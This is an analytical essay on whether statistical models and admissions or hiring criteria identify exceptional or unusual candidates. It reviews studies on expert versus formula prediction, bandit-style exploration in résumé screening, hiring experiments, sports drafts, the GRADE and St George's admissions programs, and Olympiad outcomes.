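Under their strictest correction for overfitting, the formula no longer outperformed the experts on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform it on any. Recht cites an earlier review of 136 predictions in many fields, in which formulas were clearly better in 46% of cases and experts in fewer than 6%.

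If the normal model from the first section holds, formulas also beat experts at identifying the very best workers. A formula with a correlation of 0.44 would place about 10% of the true top 1% of workers in its own top 1%, while experts with a correlation of 0.28 would place about 5% in theirs. The pooled studies can't confirm this because they cover only about 2,000 workers in total, very few of them exceptional. Most of the formulas were also outcome models or simple sums, so the results don't support models trained to copy reviewers.

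Inconsistency among reviewers can help unusual candidates, because some get in by luck. Suppose reviewers' scores for a certain type of candidate average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 that depends only on who reads the file, and the bar is 70. About 16% of these candidates get in. A model trained to imitate these reviewers predicts 60 for all of them, so none get in. This removes an error if the reviewers are right about this type on average, but if they are wrong, these candidates lose their only way in, and the selector will get no results that could reveal the mistake.

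### The broken leg

Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book and gave what became the standard counterexample to relying on formulas alone. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. The table doesn't include injuries, so its prediction stays at 90%.

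Recht's formula must give Glotz the same prediction whether or not he has a broken leg, because x is the same in both cases. Similarly, if a scientist has a four-year gap in her CV because she worked in a classified laboratory, a model could score her like anyone else with a four-year gap. Adding a column for classified work would help only a little at first. If there were only two past cases, shrinkage would keep her estimate near the average. People can do better here because they can use what they know about broken legs and classified laboratories without needing similar past cases.

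Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things. He proposed counting how often they are right when they claim an exception, and ignoring them if they do worse than the table. Recht thinks this decides the result in advance, because a rule built from averages wins almost by definition when predictions are scored by their average accuracy.

In an invented example covering 1,000 Fridays, an expert spots two broken legs that the table misses but wrongly overrides it on 20 ordinary Fridays. Her accuracy is 1.8 percentage points lower than the table's, but she is still the better choice if missing a broken leg is more than ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake. So a selector who cares mainly about exceptional success could reasonably accept many bad exceptions, provided that the good ones really occur.

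### Do experts' exceptions turn out well?

Models trained on past judgements mostly don't push unusual cases down in low-skilled service jobs. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the firms introduced it stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days.

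The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location.

Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign in it that the managers were choosing better workers who happened to leave sooner. They also compared high scorers whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month with the lower scorers hired ahead of them. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds and 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% gap was statistically uncertain.

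This is good evidence against letting managers overrule a test freely in that kind of job, but it is weaker evidence about outliers. The managers were hiring people with low scores, who were not necessarily unusual, and 99 days of data entry is too short for an exceptional career. The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicant turned down an offer. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled work.

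Comparing averages can also miss useful knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts may add information even when their predictions are poor. A reviewer whose forecasts were always exactly 20 points too low would have a large average error, but adding 20 to each forecast would make them all correct.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a procedure. They first divide the cases into groups within which no model from a chosen class can usefully predict the outcome. They then check whether the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcome inside each group. If they do, a simple regression on the expert's predictions will beat every model in the class within that group. Otherwise, the procedure gives the expert no weight.

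One study compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The two groups did about equally well overall. But in one subset of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified every patient as having a collapsed lung. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in that subset, and each radiologist's judgements correlated more strongly with the true diagnosis than any algorithm's did.

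The gain is smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 were ill and 42 healthy. The first radiologist therefore cleared 18 healthy patients and missed 17 sick ones, so she got one more case right than the algorithms did. Her judgement contained information that the algorithms' output lacked, but letting her decide would have achieved almost nothing unless false alarms were worse than missed cases. The "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of her advantage could come from sharing their habits.

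These patients made up nearly a third of the sample, and the radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the algorithms, so these were not broken-leg cases either. In a second test, people looked at photographs of teams who had tried to solve an escape room and guessed which teams had succeeded. They were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best model, yet their guesses still contained information that the model's predictions lacked. An employer can use the procedure to find out where experts are worth consulting, but it needs enough cases in each group to estimate a correlation, so it can't be used for a one-off case like the broken leg.

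### What more data would change

Suppose there are now 200 past cases of the unusual type from the shrinkage example, and their outcomes still average 80. An outcome model's estimate rises from 55 to 78.6, and candidates of this type go to the top of the list. If reviewers had scored the same people at 40 on average, an imitation model's estimate would fall from 48.3 to 40.5, because shrinkage offsets less of the reviewers' low scores when there are more cases.

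The statistics alone therefore justify only part of the claim that models push unusual cases down. A model that shrinks its estimates toward the average gives a type with few past cases a score near that average, whatever the type's true quality. Such a score leads to rejection where few candidates get in and acceptance where most do. A lasting push downward requires labels that undervalue the type, and how reviewers label it will differ between committees.

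Training either kind of model on more cases would not help the scientist from the classified laboratory. The form records only a four-year gap, so until someone asks her what she was doing, her score will be the average for everyone with such a gap.

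## What has exploration found in hiring?

An employer that never interviews a certain kind of applicant can't find out that it was wrong about them. Suppose it knows that 30% of its usual applicants are worth hiring. It interviews five people from an unfamiliar training course, where 40% of graduates are worth hiring. There is a one in three chance that it finds at most one good candidate among the five. If that happens, it will estimate the course's rate at 20% or lower and go back to its usual applicants, so the estimate never changes.

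An employer that makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the course will tend to correct it. If only 20% of the course's graduates were worth hiring, there would be about a one in four chance that two or more of the five did well. If that happened, the employer would keep interviewing people from the course, and the disappointing results would lower its estimate. A system that sees results only for the people it picks therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

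The remedy is exploration, which means choosing some candidates partly to learn about them.

### A bonus for model uncertainty

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, so she has to divide her money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has hardly tried. In a contextual bandit, she also sees some information before each choice.

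In *Hiring as Exploration* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Li and colleagues treat résumé screening as a bandit problem. The firm sees a résumé and decides whether to interview the applicant. Its payoff is a hire, minus the cost of the interview. Li and colleagues found no reports of a firm using a bandit method to hire.

One common solution is the upper confidence bound rule, which ranks candidates by

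score = estimate + a × standard error.

The standard error measures the model's uncertainty, and *a* sets how much weight it gets. Here are two types of applicant, with *a* set to 1. The estimate is the chance that an interview leads to a hire.

| Type | Estimate | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| B, at first | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| B, after many more interviews | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

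The employer starts by interviewing type B, despite its lower estimate. B's standard error of 0.08 corresponds to about 29 past interviews. If new results leave its estimate at 0.25, B falls behind A once the error drops below 0.07, after about nine more interviews. When the error reaches 0.03, A is well ahead. If B's results are better than expected, its estimate rises and it may stay ahead without the bonus.

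A larger a means more exploration. In the earlier shrinkage example, the common type had an estimate of 61.4, with a standard error of about 1.4. The unusual type, with only two past cases, had an estimate of 55.0, with a standard error of about 5.8. Adding one standard error to each estimate (a = 1) keeps the common type ahead, 62.8 to 60.8. Adding 1.96 standard errors (a = 1.96) puts the unusual type ahead, 66.3 to 64.1, so it gets a trial.

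Thompson sampling explores by chance instead. For each type, it draws one value at random from the range of averages that are plausible given the data, then picks the type with the highest draw. It would pick type B about 27% of the time at first and about 8% once type B's error had fallen to 0.03. Every type keeps some chance of a trial, but the same application could succeed one day and fail the next, which an employer might find hard to explain to applicants.

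Both methods give a bonus for uncertainty in the model's estimates, not for spread in the outcomes. Suppose an employer has 400 past cases of one type, with a standard deviation of 20 in their results, and four cases of another, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 2.5, so the second type gets the larger bonus even though its results vary less. With enough data, both bonuses shrink to almost nothing, even if one type still produces all the exceptional successes. An employer who wants those successes needs a separate bonus for spread, such as the potential score that Kleinberg and Raghu proposed for teams.

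### Testing the idea on 88,666 applications

Li and colleagues tested the upper confidence bound rule on records from a large US company that hires for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Each opening drew about 200 applications. Recruiters screened the online applications without meeting the applicants and rejected 95% of them. Interviewing took skilled employees away from other work, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

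The data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Li and colleagues trained two models on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each model choose as many of the 39,947 later applicants as the recruiters had interviewed. This was a simulation on past records, so neither model affected who got an interview.

Both models started from the same regression, which predicted whether an interviewed applicant would be hired. It was only modestly accurate, ranking an interviewee the firm hired above one it didn't hire 64% of the time. The supervised learning model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus to the predictions, with a = 1.96. After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues updated both models with whatever new results they had.

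The bonus is

√[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)],

where x lists the applicant's recorded features, x̄ is the average applicant, and V records how much the features varied in the training data. V grows as cases accumulate, which shrinks the bonus. With a single yes-or-no feature, an applicant who shares it with 1% of past cases gets a bonus about ten times as large as one who shares it with half of them.

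This is close to a direct reward for being an outlier in the strict sense. The formula doesn't include results, so it can't favour types whose results vary widely. Li and colleagues describe the model as selecting for "statistical upside potential", but that upside is in the estimated chance of getting hired.

| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
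| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. They received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because the data contained fewer of them and partly because their other features were less common.

Which applicants counted as unusual depended on the features the model was given. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's choices fell to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were the largest racial or ethnic group, so including that information had made them look typical. Without it, their less common education and work histories stood out. The estimated share of interviews leading to a hire fell only slightly.

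### Filling in the missing results

The hiring figures for the two models are estimates, because recruiters did not interview most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem, known as selective labels, in three ways.

The 32% and 27% figures come from reweighting. If a model chose many applicants of a kind that recruiters seldom interviewed, the few they did interview counted for more. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. They did have a little, such as the name of an applicant's university, when the models saw only its rank and location.

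Reweighting also requires some interviewed applicants who resemble each of the model's choices. Li and colleagues found that everyone the models chose had some estimated chance of being interviewed by the recruiters. But when that chance is small, the estimate for many applicants depends on the few who were interviewed, and this is most likely for the unusual applicants the exploring model is designed to select. In their illustration, the model selects 50 theatre graduates, of whom recruiters had interviewed only five. If those five were better than their résumés suggested, the estimate for the other 45 would be too high.

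A second comparison used only people who had been interviewed, so every result was known. Li and colleagues compared the supervised-learning and exploring models with a third model, trained to mimic the recruiters' choices. They took the quarter of interviewees each model ranked highest, then looked at the people selected by only one model in each pair. The firm had hired 18% of those selected only by the supervised-learning model, compared with 7% of those selected only by the mimicking model. When they compared the exploring model with the mimicking model, the figures were 20% and 6%.

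The gap is large, but range restriction puts the mimicking model at a disadvantage. The comparison includes only applicants whom recruiters had already picked for an interview, so it can't show how well recruiters screened out hopeless applicants.

The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let Li and colleagues check whether recruiters could spot quality that the data missed. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot such quality, the applicants passed by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones. They did not, which supports the reweighted estimates.

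The same random assignment identifies borderline applicants, who were interviewed only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. The firm hired about 8.5% of the borderline applicants whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of those it scored lower. For the supervised learning model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are about the size of their standard errors, so they could easily be chance. Splitting borderline applicants at the median should produce a smaller gap than selecting a model's top choices, but this test gives little independent support for a threefold improvement.

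### Did the exploring model learn anything?

On these estimates, exploration led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than supervised learning. The gap seemed to close by the end of the 16-month test, mainly because the supervised model's results got worse, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure of any difference between the two approaches.

Li and colleagues found no evidence that either model learned during the test. The exploring model's choices differed from the start because of the bonus, and nothing suggests that it discovered a type of applicant the firm had underrated. The supervised learning model started with data from 2,617 interviews, and Li and colleagues note that exploration is less valuable when the initial data are rich. The study is stronger evidence that a firm can explore with little loss than that exploration finds hidden talent.

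The researchers could demonstrate learning only by changing the data. In one simulation, they raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until every one of them would have been hired. The exploring model soon picked Black applicants almost exclusively. The supervised model did the same much later, because it rarely chose Black applicants and so collected little data on their improvement. In other simulations, a group's quality fell, and the exploring model chose far fewer of its members once it had learned of the change. These changes are extreme, but they show how the feedback loop delays learning in a model that never explores.

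Employers can also explore without an algorithm. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, which found that temporary affirmative-action rules can permanently raise minority representation. We would expect this if some employers had been underrating people they seldom hired, but the rules could also have lasting effects for other reasons, such as new recruitment networks.

### What counted as quality

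The study's main limit is that it counts an applicant as high quality if the firm would hire them. Employees interviewed each candidate, graded them on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, and voted. That is still a human judgement, though made later and with more information than the recruiters had. If interviewers reject brilliant but odd candidates, more exploration will only make the model better at predicting those rejections.

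The candidate also had to accept the offer, so a strong candidate who turned it down for a better one counted as a failure. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis counting every offer as a success, whether or not the candidate accepted, and got similar results. The exploring model again chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and the supervised learning model chose fewer.

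Li and colleagues had very little information about performance on the job. Only 180 people in the relevant comparison had a mid-year rating, and only 233 had promotion records. People whom the mimicking model scored highly were less likely to get the top rating. The exploring model's scores had almost no relationship with ratings but a clear positive one with promotion. When they trained it on offers instead of hires, its scores had some relationship with ratings and none with promotion. With samples this small, I would not read much into either pattern.

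None of this measures exceptional performance. About 13% of rated workers received the highest of only three grades, and a group of 180 people would include about two from the top 1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may want potential superstars and that they could not test for this.

### Who benefits when someone hires the untried?

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired people at random and followed what happened to them. She did this on oDesk, an online marketplace for hiring freelancers around the world. When a job ended, the employer had to post a public rating of the worker from one to five. A worker with no past jobs had no ratings, which made it hard to get a first job.

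Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for about ten hours of work copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random. The other 2,815 formed a control group. Random hiring avoids the selective labels problem. The Army Air Forces avoided it in a similar way in 1943, when they trained pilots regardless of their test scores.

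Pallais rated everyone she hired on their actual performance. Half got only the short, uninformative comment typical of the site. In the other half, workers who earned a rating of at least four also got a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Research-ethics rules prevented her from posting detailed comments about weaker workers, who made up 17% of those she hired.

Getting one of these jobs roughly tripled inexperienced workers' earnings over the next two months. The detailed comments raised average earnings further, though they helped workers who had performed well and hurt those who had performed poorly.

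The benefit seems to have come from information about the workers. Workers in both groups had done the same job, so skills learned on the job can't explain the extra effect of the detailed comments. Workers' prospects also improved only when their ratings appeared, not when other employers could see merely that someone had hired them.

Pallais paid for this with help from research grants. At ten hours each and no more than $3 an hour, the wages would have come to less than $29,000, and she also spent time managing the workers. The work produced nothing useful to her. The gains went to the workers and to the employers who hired them afterwards, so an ordinary employer would have had little reason to run the same trial. A worker could compensate the employer by accepting lower pay at first, but minimum wages can prevent this, and employers may take a very low asking wage as a sign of poor quality.

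To check whether the workers she hired had simply taken jobs from others, Pallais compared the site's 74 job categories. In those most affected by the experiment, total employment rose and average wages fell relative to the rest, so established workers may have borne some of the cost. Under assumptions she considers plausible, the benefits to the market over six months still exceeded the cost. This part of the evidence is weaker because she did not randomise the categories.

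The experiment shows that employers can overlook good workers simply because nobody has tried them. It provides little evidence about exceptional success, because data entry at $3 an hour offers little opportunity for it and these workers were untried but not particularly unusual.

Pallais was also learning about individuals, who could take their ratings to another employer. The interviews chosen by the exploring model in the Li study provide information about types of applicant, and that information stays inside the firm. A company that learned that theatre graduates make good analysts could use that knowledge for years, even if the first one it hired left. Li and colleagues point out that the advantage would shrink if competitors also explored and began hiring the same people.

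### What baseball teams pay for risk

An employer has more reason to pay for a trial if workers who do well can't leave for better pay elsewhere. Baseball's reserve clause offers a way to test this because it tied new major-league players to one team. Players couldn't negotiate their salaries for the first three years, could go to arbitration after that, and could bargain with other teams only after six years.

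Bollinger and Hotchkiss studied the salaries of non-pitchers from 1987 to 1993. They measured risk by how much a player's hits, home runs and other statistics varied from season to season. Among tied players with two to five seasons of experience, one whose variance was a standard deviation above the mean earned 7% more than a player with the same average performance and typical variance. The premium was 8.6% for those who had stayed with the same team.

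For free agents, who can bargain with other teams, the premium was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the theory in *Hiring Risky Workers* that employers pay for upside only when they have some hold over the worker. However, the estimated premium for free agents was a little under half that for players tied to their team, and the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two really differ.

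This is also only indirect evidence about recruits. The premium was zero or negative for players with two seasons or fewer, and appeared only after teams had seen how much a player's results varied. Some of that variation has no option value, because a team can drop a bad player but can't keep only a player's good seasons. And salaries show what teams were willing to pay, not whether the riskier players became stars more often.

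Teams and players shared the cost of the trial. Teams subsidised the minor leagues, where they could watch recruits before promoting them. Minor-league players and first-year major-league players all earned essentially the same salary, however good they were. The reserve clause then let teams keep some of the gain from players who succeeded, until those players were free to sign elsewhere.

### Are unfamiliar players undervalued in the NFL draft?

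In the annual draft of the National Football League (NFL), the top US league in American football, teams take turns choosing about 250 college players. Hendricks, DeBrock and Koenker (2003) used the draft in *Uncertainty, Hiring, and Subsequent Performance* to study two opposing effects of uncertainty. Teams may rate players lower if they come from groups whose records are a less reliable guide to performance, a practice economists call statistical discrimination. Or teams may rate those same players higher for their option value. From players' later success, the researchers concluded that both effects influence whom teams choose.

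Players' later careers can help separate the two effects. If teams are too wary of an unfamiliar group, the players they do draft from it should perform better on average than others chosen at the same point in the draft. Those players should instead perform worse on average, with a few doing extremely well, if teams are drafting them for a small chance of finding a star.

A newer study suggests that NFL teams are somewhat too cautious in the draft. *Elite Programs and NFL Careers* (Holbrook, 2025) compared players drafted between 2000 and 2024 who had similar college statistics and similar scholarship offers from high school. Teams chose players from stronger college programs earlier, by 0.14 of a round, or about five places, for each standard deviation of program strength. These players did not reliably perform better, earn more over their careers or play more games, and they spent slightly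 fewer years in the league.

Holbrook interprets the early selection as a reward for the college's name. Teams may also find players from famous programs easier to assess, and accept slightly less potential for that certainty. In either case, teams seem to slightly undervalue players from weaker programs, despite having years of detailed statistics on them.

Teams also seem to give up too much for the most sought-after players. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2013) compared what teams gave up for draft picks in trades with the value the chosen players provided beyond their pay, and found that teams significantly overvalued the top picks. But if one transformational player is worth far more to a team than several good ones, giving up a lot for the best chance of getting him could be sensible, even if the average return is poor.

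The Holbrook study covers only drafted players. It can show that teams draft players from weaker programs a few places too late, but not how many good ones go undrafted.

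## Do admissions criteria find people who go on to exceptional success?

A university may wait decades to learn whether an applicant did something exceptional, while a football team knows within a few seasons how a recruit has turned out. When a university automates admissions, the easiest thing to train the system to predict is therefore the university's own past decisions.

### Two programs that copied a committee

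In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places, and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes how he studied the staff's choices and adjusted the program to match them. By 1979 its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

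The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview for this reason alone. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program copied the panel's existing bias and added none of its own.

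As in the Amazon case, this is mainly evidence of copied prejudice. Nobody seems to have recorded how the program treated applicants with unusual histories, and we can't infer it from the high correlation. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the program's top quarter would include only 84% of the panel's top quarter. At 0.90, it would include 77%. The program would therefore have passed over roughly 80 to 115 of the 500 people the panel would have interviewed each year. Many were probably borderline cases that the panel itself might have graded differently on another day, but some could have been outliers.

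In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that Franglen responded to him, "It used to be worse". The school took steps to prevent a repeat and offered places to three people it had rejected.

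*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a more modern imitation model, which the University of Texas at Austin built for admissions to its computer science PhD. Waters and Miikkulainen trained it on the committee's decisions about 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, and the department used it to help sort 588 applications in 2013.

GRADE correctly predicted the committee's decision for 87.1% of applicants, barely better than the 84.4% it would have got right by predicting that everyone would be rejected. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, but only about a tenth of those admitted. Reviewers could see GRADE's scores that year, which may have shifted their decisions toward its predictions.

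The training data included 714 institutions, or about one for every two applications. For institutions with few past applicants, GRADE shrank its estimates toward the admission rate for institutions with at most two. It had no data on publications, awards, the applicant's undergraduate subject or who wrote the recommendation letters.

Waters and Miikkulainen knew about these gaps and asked reviewers to cover them. GRADE marked 413 of the 588 applicants as likely rejections. A reviewer quickly checked each of these files for things such as publications, odd CV items and unusual home institutions, and did a full review if she disagreed with the score. Each check took around four minutes, about a fifth as long as a full review.

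The checks were needed because when GRADE and a reviewer disagreed, GRADE's score was usually lower. The largest gaps were for files that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 out of 5 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4, possibly because the applicants had publications that GRADE had no data on. The committee still rejected many of these applicants. There is no way to tell how many good applicants a four-minute check missed. Steve Rolston, a physicist quoted by Inside Higher Ed, argued that telling reviewers the algorithm's result will inevitably bias how they read the file.

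The department announced in December 2020, amid criticism on Twitter, that it no longer used GRADE. Texas Standard reports that it had stopped in early 2020. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department mentioned the system's potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the system had become too difficult to maintain. GRADE had been used for seven years, apparently without an audit of its effects.

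Newer work hasn't filled this gap. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction* (Heidari Far and Tabrizi, 2026) uses about 13,000 self-reported results to predict who gets into graduate programs, so its model also imitates admissions decisions. No published study seems to have measured how AI scoring of applications or essays affects unusual applicants, or what the rejected ones went on to do. A university could measure the first of these by repeating GRADE's 2012 trial season, when reviewers scored files without seeing the system's output, and comparing the two sets of scores for its most unusual applicants.

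### Which criteria predict results at the top?

Copying a committee would be less worrying if its criteria found exceptional people. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Less than 0.5% of Americans attend these colleges, but their former students include a quarter of US senators and more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives.

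These figures could mean that the colleges choose well, or that attending one improves a student's chances of success. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, separated these explanations using college admissions records linked to tax data. They started with applicants on a college's waiting list, some of whom eventually got in. Other Ivy-Plus colleges did not favour the applicants who got in, as they should have if the college had picked the more promising ones. This suggests that the last few places depended on things unrelated to later success, such as whether the orchestra needed a particular instrument.

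Comparing the lucky and unlucky applicants therefore gives an estimate of what the college itself adds. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average public flagship raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller, so a study of average earnings alone would have missed most of these gains.

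This complicates any test of admissions criteria. If colleges admit people for playing the oboe, oboists will do well later even if playing the oboe is unrelated to their potential. In the 2023 working paper, Chetty and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how each applicant would have done at an average Ivy-Plus college. They then compared applicants whom admissions staff rated above the median with those they rated lower.

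| Outcome | Rate for applicants with low ratings | Change with a high academic rating | Change with a high non-academic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of earners (predicted from employer at 25) | 11.4% | +3.6 points | No significant change |
| Elite graduate school | 8.4% | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Prestigious firm | 22.4% | +7.3 points | No significant change |

The rates in the first column are for applicants who were neither recruited athletes nor children of alumni. Children of alumni were slightly less likely than others to reach the top 1%, and athletes were much less likely to attend elite graduate schools or join prestigious firms. Test scores predicted these outcomes well, and the academic rating added to what they predicted. School grades predicted almost nothing except when comparing students at the same high school. That may be because nearly all applicants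 to these colleges have grades close to the maximum, and Chetty and colleagues warn that grades may predict better elsewhere.

The non-academic rating covers extracurricular activities and leadership, and it was much higher for students from private schools than for other students with the same test scores. It seems to measure polish more than unusualness, so the last column isn't proof that colleges should ignore whatever makes an applicant unusual.

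Graduate schools and prestigious firms probably select for many of the same credentials as admissions staff, so an academic rating that predicts admission to an elite graduate school is partly predicting another committee's decision. Earnings are less affected by this overlap, and a high academic rating is associated with only a modest gain in them. Even with a high rating, about 85% of these applicants would not be expected to reach the top 1% of earners.

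### The physics GRE dispute

Other research seems to show that test scores are nearly useless. Many US graduate schools have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include a general test and subject tests such as physics. *Typical Physics Ph.D. Admissions Criteria Limit Access to Underrepresented Groups* (Miller and colleagues, 2019) covers nearly 4,000 students enrolled in 27 physics PhD programs. Physics World reported that only undergraduate grades and the program's ranking predicted who would finish, and that physics GRE scores had no significant effect.

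In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), the physicist Michael Weissman criticized the analysis in a study of physics Ph.D. admissions. He argued that, among other errors, the study used a restricted range of scores, hid the test's value by comparing students within program tiers, and treated a failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none.

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access*", replied that range restriction was not a concern for the physics test. The middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points on it, compared with 49 for all physicists who took it. They conceded a minor problem with the general test's quantitative section, where they said their students' range was about two-thirds of the full range, but their table shows 10 points against 22, which is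 less than half.

Selection can hide how well test scores predict success even when enrolled students have a wide range of scores. Suppose test scores and recommendation letters are unrelated to each other, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with success. A program adds them up and admits the top 10% of applicants. The standard deviation of test scores among those admitted is still 76% of what it was among all applicants, but the correlation between test scores and success has dropped from 0.4 to 0.1. This happens because the students admitted with weak scores had excellent letters, which also predict success. Miller and colleagues could adjust for grades, but their models did not include letters or research experience.

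Their results are also less negative than the headline. When they dropped the program tiers from the model, the physics GRE coefficient was 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0031, just short of statistical significance. That implies a man who scored 20 percentile points above his program's average had about an 81% chance of finishing, compared with 78% for one who scored 20 points below. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from almost no difference to about eight percentage points. So the test is a weak predictor of finishing among people already admitted.

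Test scores could help predict who will make a major discovery even if they don't predict who will finish. Miller and colleagues themselves point out that most students who leave do so for non-academic reasons, such as a bad relationship with a supervisor. Their suggestion that scores that can't identify finishers can't identify "the best" therefore doesn't follow.

### Do scores still matter among the very best?

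To find out whether admissions criteria identify people who go on to exceptional success, you need a test hard enough to separate people who would all get top marks on an ordinary one. The International Mathematical Olympiad is among the hardest. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who try to solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. The table shows how much later success rose with 11 extra points (one standard deviation), calculated from the paper's estimates for a single point.

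| Later achievement | Share of all participants | Increase with 11 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | 11 points |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 1.1 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.3 points |

In relative terms, the score matters more for the rarer achievements. An extra 11 points is associated with an increase in the PhD rate of half the average rate, and an increase in the rate of becoming a congress speaker of the full average rate. The Fields Medal row is based on only about nine people, so I wouldn't rely on it. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

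Agarwal and Gaule also tested whether doing well at the Olympiad helps a career directly, by impressing universities. They compared people just above and just below the medal cut-offs and found no sign that a better medal made a PhD more likely.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT because ordinary school tests were too easy to tell them apart. The SAT is a college entrance test designed for students about four years older. Even within the top 1% for their age, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than those who barely qualified.

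At least in mathematics and science, ability seems to keep mattering at high levels, contrary to the popular idea that it stops mattering above some threshold. A selector who wants exceptional results in these fields shouldn't ignore differences between high scores. GRADE ignored them by treating every quantitative GRE score above the 90th percentile as the same.

### The winners with no early score

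A test can be very good at selecting people who go on to exceptional success and still miss nearly all such people. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) checked how many of about 2,100 people who won major science prizes between 2010 and 2023 had competed in the international Olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology.

Among gold medallists at the mathematical Olympiad, one in 56 had won a major prize. Caltech had the highest rate of any university, at one in 862 undergraduates. But only 5% of all the prize winners had taken part in any of the five Olympiads. Even in mathematics, only 12.6% of prizes went to people who had competed in the mathematical Olympiad.

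About one in 4,100 undergraduates at ten leading universities, including Caltech, won a prize, a far lower rate than in the Olympiad group. But there were more than 800,000 of these undergraduates, and about 200 won prizes, compared with 107 people from the Olympiads.

The early score also predicts later success better in some fields than in others. Former biology Olympiad competitors had won no prizes, and former chemistry Olympiad competitors had won one in total. The biology contest began in 1990, so its alumni have had less time to win prizes, but the chemistry contest began in 1968.

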